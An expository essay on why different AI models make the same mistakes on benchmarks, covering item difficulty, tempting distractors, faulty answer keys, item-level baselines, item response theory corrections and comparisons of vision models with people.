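Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They measured similarity with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that a company's own fine-tuned or distilled versions would not inflate the scores. This comparison can still include related models, because one company can train a model on the outputs of another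 company's model.

### Why unrelated models make the same mistakes

Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to make independent models fail on the same ones. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were spread randomly over all the questions, each model would miss 10% of the questions the other missed. If the errors all fell on the hardest fifth of the questions, and each model independently had a 50% chance of missing each of those, it would miss 50% of the questions the other missed.

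In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 language models labelled how pairs of sentences relate. On one dataset, all 32 disagreed with the human label on 38 items. If the models had failed independently at their overall error rates, the expected number of such items would have been far below one. According to the paper, differences in difficulty between items could produce such clusters without any shared fault in the models.

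When two models both get a question wrong, a tempting wrong option makes them more likely to give the same answer. If 80% of wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and 10% to each of the others, two independent models that are both wrong will match 66% of the time, which is above the HELM average.

The evidence that certain wrong options attract many models varies by test. *ADAGE* (2026) gave 14 models analogy questions in three languages and measured the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option. The share was 65% in Arabic, 62% in Japanese and 53% in Amharic, against a stated baseline of 33%. That baseline is too low, because some option will come out ahead by chance. If five models chose at random among three wrong options, the most popular would get 56% of their answers on average. The Amharic figure may therefore reflect little or no convergence.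 On the visual puzzles of *Mind's Eye* (2026), models did not significantly prefer the wrong option that the designers had marked as the distractor, and their wrong answers were spread roughly evenly.

Other shared "errors" come from mistakes in the test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question on which all four models chose D but the answer key listed B. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong. Wrong keys cause a larger share of the measured errors as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions and two models give the true answer to all 20. Both are marked wrong on those questions, which make up 5% of a model's errors if it has 400 but a third if it has 60. This could partly explain why agreement rises with capability.

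A preference for one answer letter can also look like shared knowledge or ignorance. The smallest model in *ADAGE* chose option D 89.6% of the time. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference among answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question.

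None of this fully explains the results of *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The questions had no answer options, yet the models overestimated and underestimated the same quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answer keys changed the average error per item by only about 5%, and models from the same family did not have distinguishably more similar errors than other models. The models may have learned similar misconceptions from similar text, but this can't be confirmed from the correlations.

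### Whether 45% error agreement is high

A better baseline than random choice is the rate at which other models give the full model's wrong answer to the same question. In the running example, the simplified model repeats 45 of the full model's 100 errors. Suppose that many unrelated models, each also 90% accurate, answer the same 1,000 questions, and that the full model's errors fall into two groups:

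- On 50 popular errors, 80% of the other models also fail, and nine in ten of those choose the full model's answer. The chance that another model repeats the error is 72%.
- On 50 unusual errors, 20% of the other models fail, and four in ten of those choose the full model's answer. The chance is 8%.

An unrelated model would then repeat 40 of the 100 errors on average. The next table compares the same 45% with three baselines. The last column divides the excess over the baseline by the largest possible excess, as kappa does.

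| What the baseline allows for | Expected error agreement | Rescaled excess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 3.3% | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and difficulty | 16.7% | 0.34 |
| Accuracy, difficulty and tempting options | 40% | 0.08 |

The simplified model looks like a partial copy compared with the first baseline, but it looks typical of unrelated models compared with the last, because chance alone would put most of them between about 33% and 47%.

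The total can still hide evidence of copying. An unrelated model would repeat, on average, about 36 of the popular errors and 4 of the unusual ones. If the simplified model's 45 consisted of 27 popular errors and 18 unusual ones, its total would be close to the expected 40, but it would have repeated more than four times the expected number of unusual errors. It therefore helps to report error agreement separately for mistakes that few other models make.

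### An item-level baseline for 38 models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, applied a baseline of this kind to 38 models on ten sets of questions, with five answers per model to each question. For each pair, they measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They then used the other 36 models to estimate $h$, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If the pair's overall error rates are $p_i$ and $p_j$, the expected agreement is

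$$\frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_i+p_j-p_i\,p_j}\;h$$

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor $h$ corrects for tempting options, but the fraction uses overall error rates, so it doesn't correct for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and $h$ is 0.5. The expected agreement is then 8.8%. If all their errors fall on the harder half of the questions, and each model is independently wrong on 60% of those, the actual agreement will be 21.4%. The rescaled excess is then 0.14, which is about the average that Tieman and Markou measured, so difficulty alone could account for their result.

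Tieman and Markou also collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a file-compression program to measure how much two models' texts shared sequential patterns. Pairs whose texts shared fewer patterns also shared fewer errors. This held on all ten sets of questions after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The average excess was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

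The partial rank correlation was modest, at −0.22. But the writing and the errors came from different tasks, so the questions alone are unlikely to explain the correlation. Something about the models probably affects which mistakes they share, though it could equally be their training data or their internal mechanisms.

### What a baseline can hide

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested whether the excess agreement that Kim, Goel and their colleagues had reported would survive a correction for difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which models the probability that model $j$ is right on item $i$ as

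$$\Pr(\text{right})=\Phi(a_i\,\theta_j+d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how strongly it separates able models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so $d_i$ also captured how tempting each wrong option was. They fitted the formula and then checked whether the models' remaining errors were still correlated. With $d_i$ fixed at zero, the correlations were strongly positive. When $d_i$ could vary, they shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

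Goel and colleagues also considered difficulty. They found models only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not significantly confound the trend with capability. But their check does not address the effect of mixing hard and easy questions, which will make models appear to fail together even if they are no more alike on the hard questions than on the easy ones.

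The correction can also remove real similarity. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, almost no excess correlation remained, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. If every model in a sample makes the same mistake, the fit treats the question as hard for all models, and this error can only be detected by adding models that answer the question correctly. The same thing happened with 40 random forests (a simple kind of prediction program) trained to predict people's incomes. They seemed unrelated until other kinds of model were added to the sample.

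Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. For example, if questions are sorted into types according to exactly which models get them right, no model's result varies within a type, so no correlation is left to explain. They therefore recommend choosing a baseline for theoretical reasons, trying several, and investigating any differences between the results. On the Hugging Face data, a more flexible fit separated the models into two clusters that followed developers and model families instead of subject matter. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of real excess agreement. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or the sample was too uniform to reveal their similarity.

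A control student with the same data and architecture is still the best comparison for testing whether a simplified model copied its teacher, but that comparison can be too strict for testing whether two models share a mechanism. If all the models learned the same mechanism from the same data, the mistakes it causes will also appear in the baseline and be counted as ordinary difficulty.

### From shared mistakes to shared mechanisms

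Two systems that process an input in the same way should produce the same output, including when it is wrong, so mistakes can be evidence about mechanisms. Goel and colleagues attribute this argument to Geirhos and colleagues and use it to justify comparing mistakes instead of internal activity. Comparing mistakes is also practical because anyone can collect them from a model whose weights are secret.

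The converse does not follow. Two models can give the same wrong answer because one memorised a false statement and the other inferred it from a misleading question. How much a shared mistake $E$ should change one's mind depends on how likely it was under each hypothesis:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid E)}{P(\text{different}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{same})}{P(E\mid \text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

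Here "same" and "different" refer to the two models' mechanisms. If the comparison models work differently from the full model, an item-level baseline estimates $P(E\mid\text{different})$. For one of the popular errors in the worked example, this probability is 0.72, so a shared answer can raise the odds of a shared mechanism by a factor of at most 1/0.72, or about 1.4. For one of the unusual errors, the probability is 0.08, and the factor can be as high as 12.5. Even many shared popular errors may not be strong evidence together, because they may all have the same outside cause, such as a misconception common in the training data.

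Different mistakes do not prove that models use different mechanisms either, because some differences can come from noise. The image networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues retrained probably work in much the same way, but they repeated only about half of one another's errors.

### Vision models and people

Comparisons with people test the argument on systems whose internal workings clearly differ. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. One kind of distortion replaced each part of the image with small, unrelated pictures of similar colours. The best vision models matched or beat the best people, but error consistency between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the newer models became more accurate by using different strategies from people.

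It is safer to infer different mechanisms from different mistakes than shared mechanisms from shared mistakes, but the low scores could have other causes. A large gap in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be, and people don't agree perfectly with one another.

The silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi avoids the second problem by using agreement between people as the standard. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it met this standard. Ranking the 45 models by accuracy put 37% of pairs in the opposite order from ranking them by error consistency. SigLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors. CLIP, trained in a similar way, was about as accurate as people, and its agreement with them was nearly as high as their agreement with one another.

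Athreya and Malladi do not infer human-like mechanisms even for the four models that reached the human level. They also tested how models group colours and objects, and a model that resembled people on one task often did not on another, with rank correlations between tasks of 0.15 to 0.62. If models and people shared a mechanism for grouping what they see, the results should have been more consistent.

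These comparisons also depend on how difficult the pictures are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues grouped distorted pictures by how far people's accuracy fell, instead of by the type or strength of the distortion. On pictures so difficult that people were guessing, people hardly agreed with one another, so a model's low agreement with people there means little. On moderately difficult pictures, two people failed on the same items more consistently than a model and a person did. But when a model and a person both failed, several models chose the person's wrong label nearly as often as another person would. One would expect this if some wrong labels are plausible regardless of the mechanism used to recognize the picture.

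### What would separate the explanations

Studies of existing models cannot isolate the cause of a shared mistake, because the possible causes occur together. Two models from one developer may share training text, architecture, fine-tuning methods and sometimes weights. Kim and colleagues' regression shows that such pairs agree more, but not which of these shared features is responsible. More accurate models also tend to be newer and larger, and may have trained on more of the same public text.

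Controlled training can separate some of these causes. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) trains pairs of models with controlled overlap in their data or tasks, then measures how similar their internal activity becomes. Measuring error agreement on the same pairs, against an item-level baseline, would show how much of that agreement comes from shared data. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers also have to intervene inside both models. If the same kind of change to corresponding components removes a shared mistake in one model but not the other, the two models probably produce that mistake differently.
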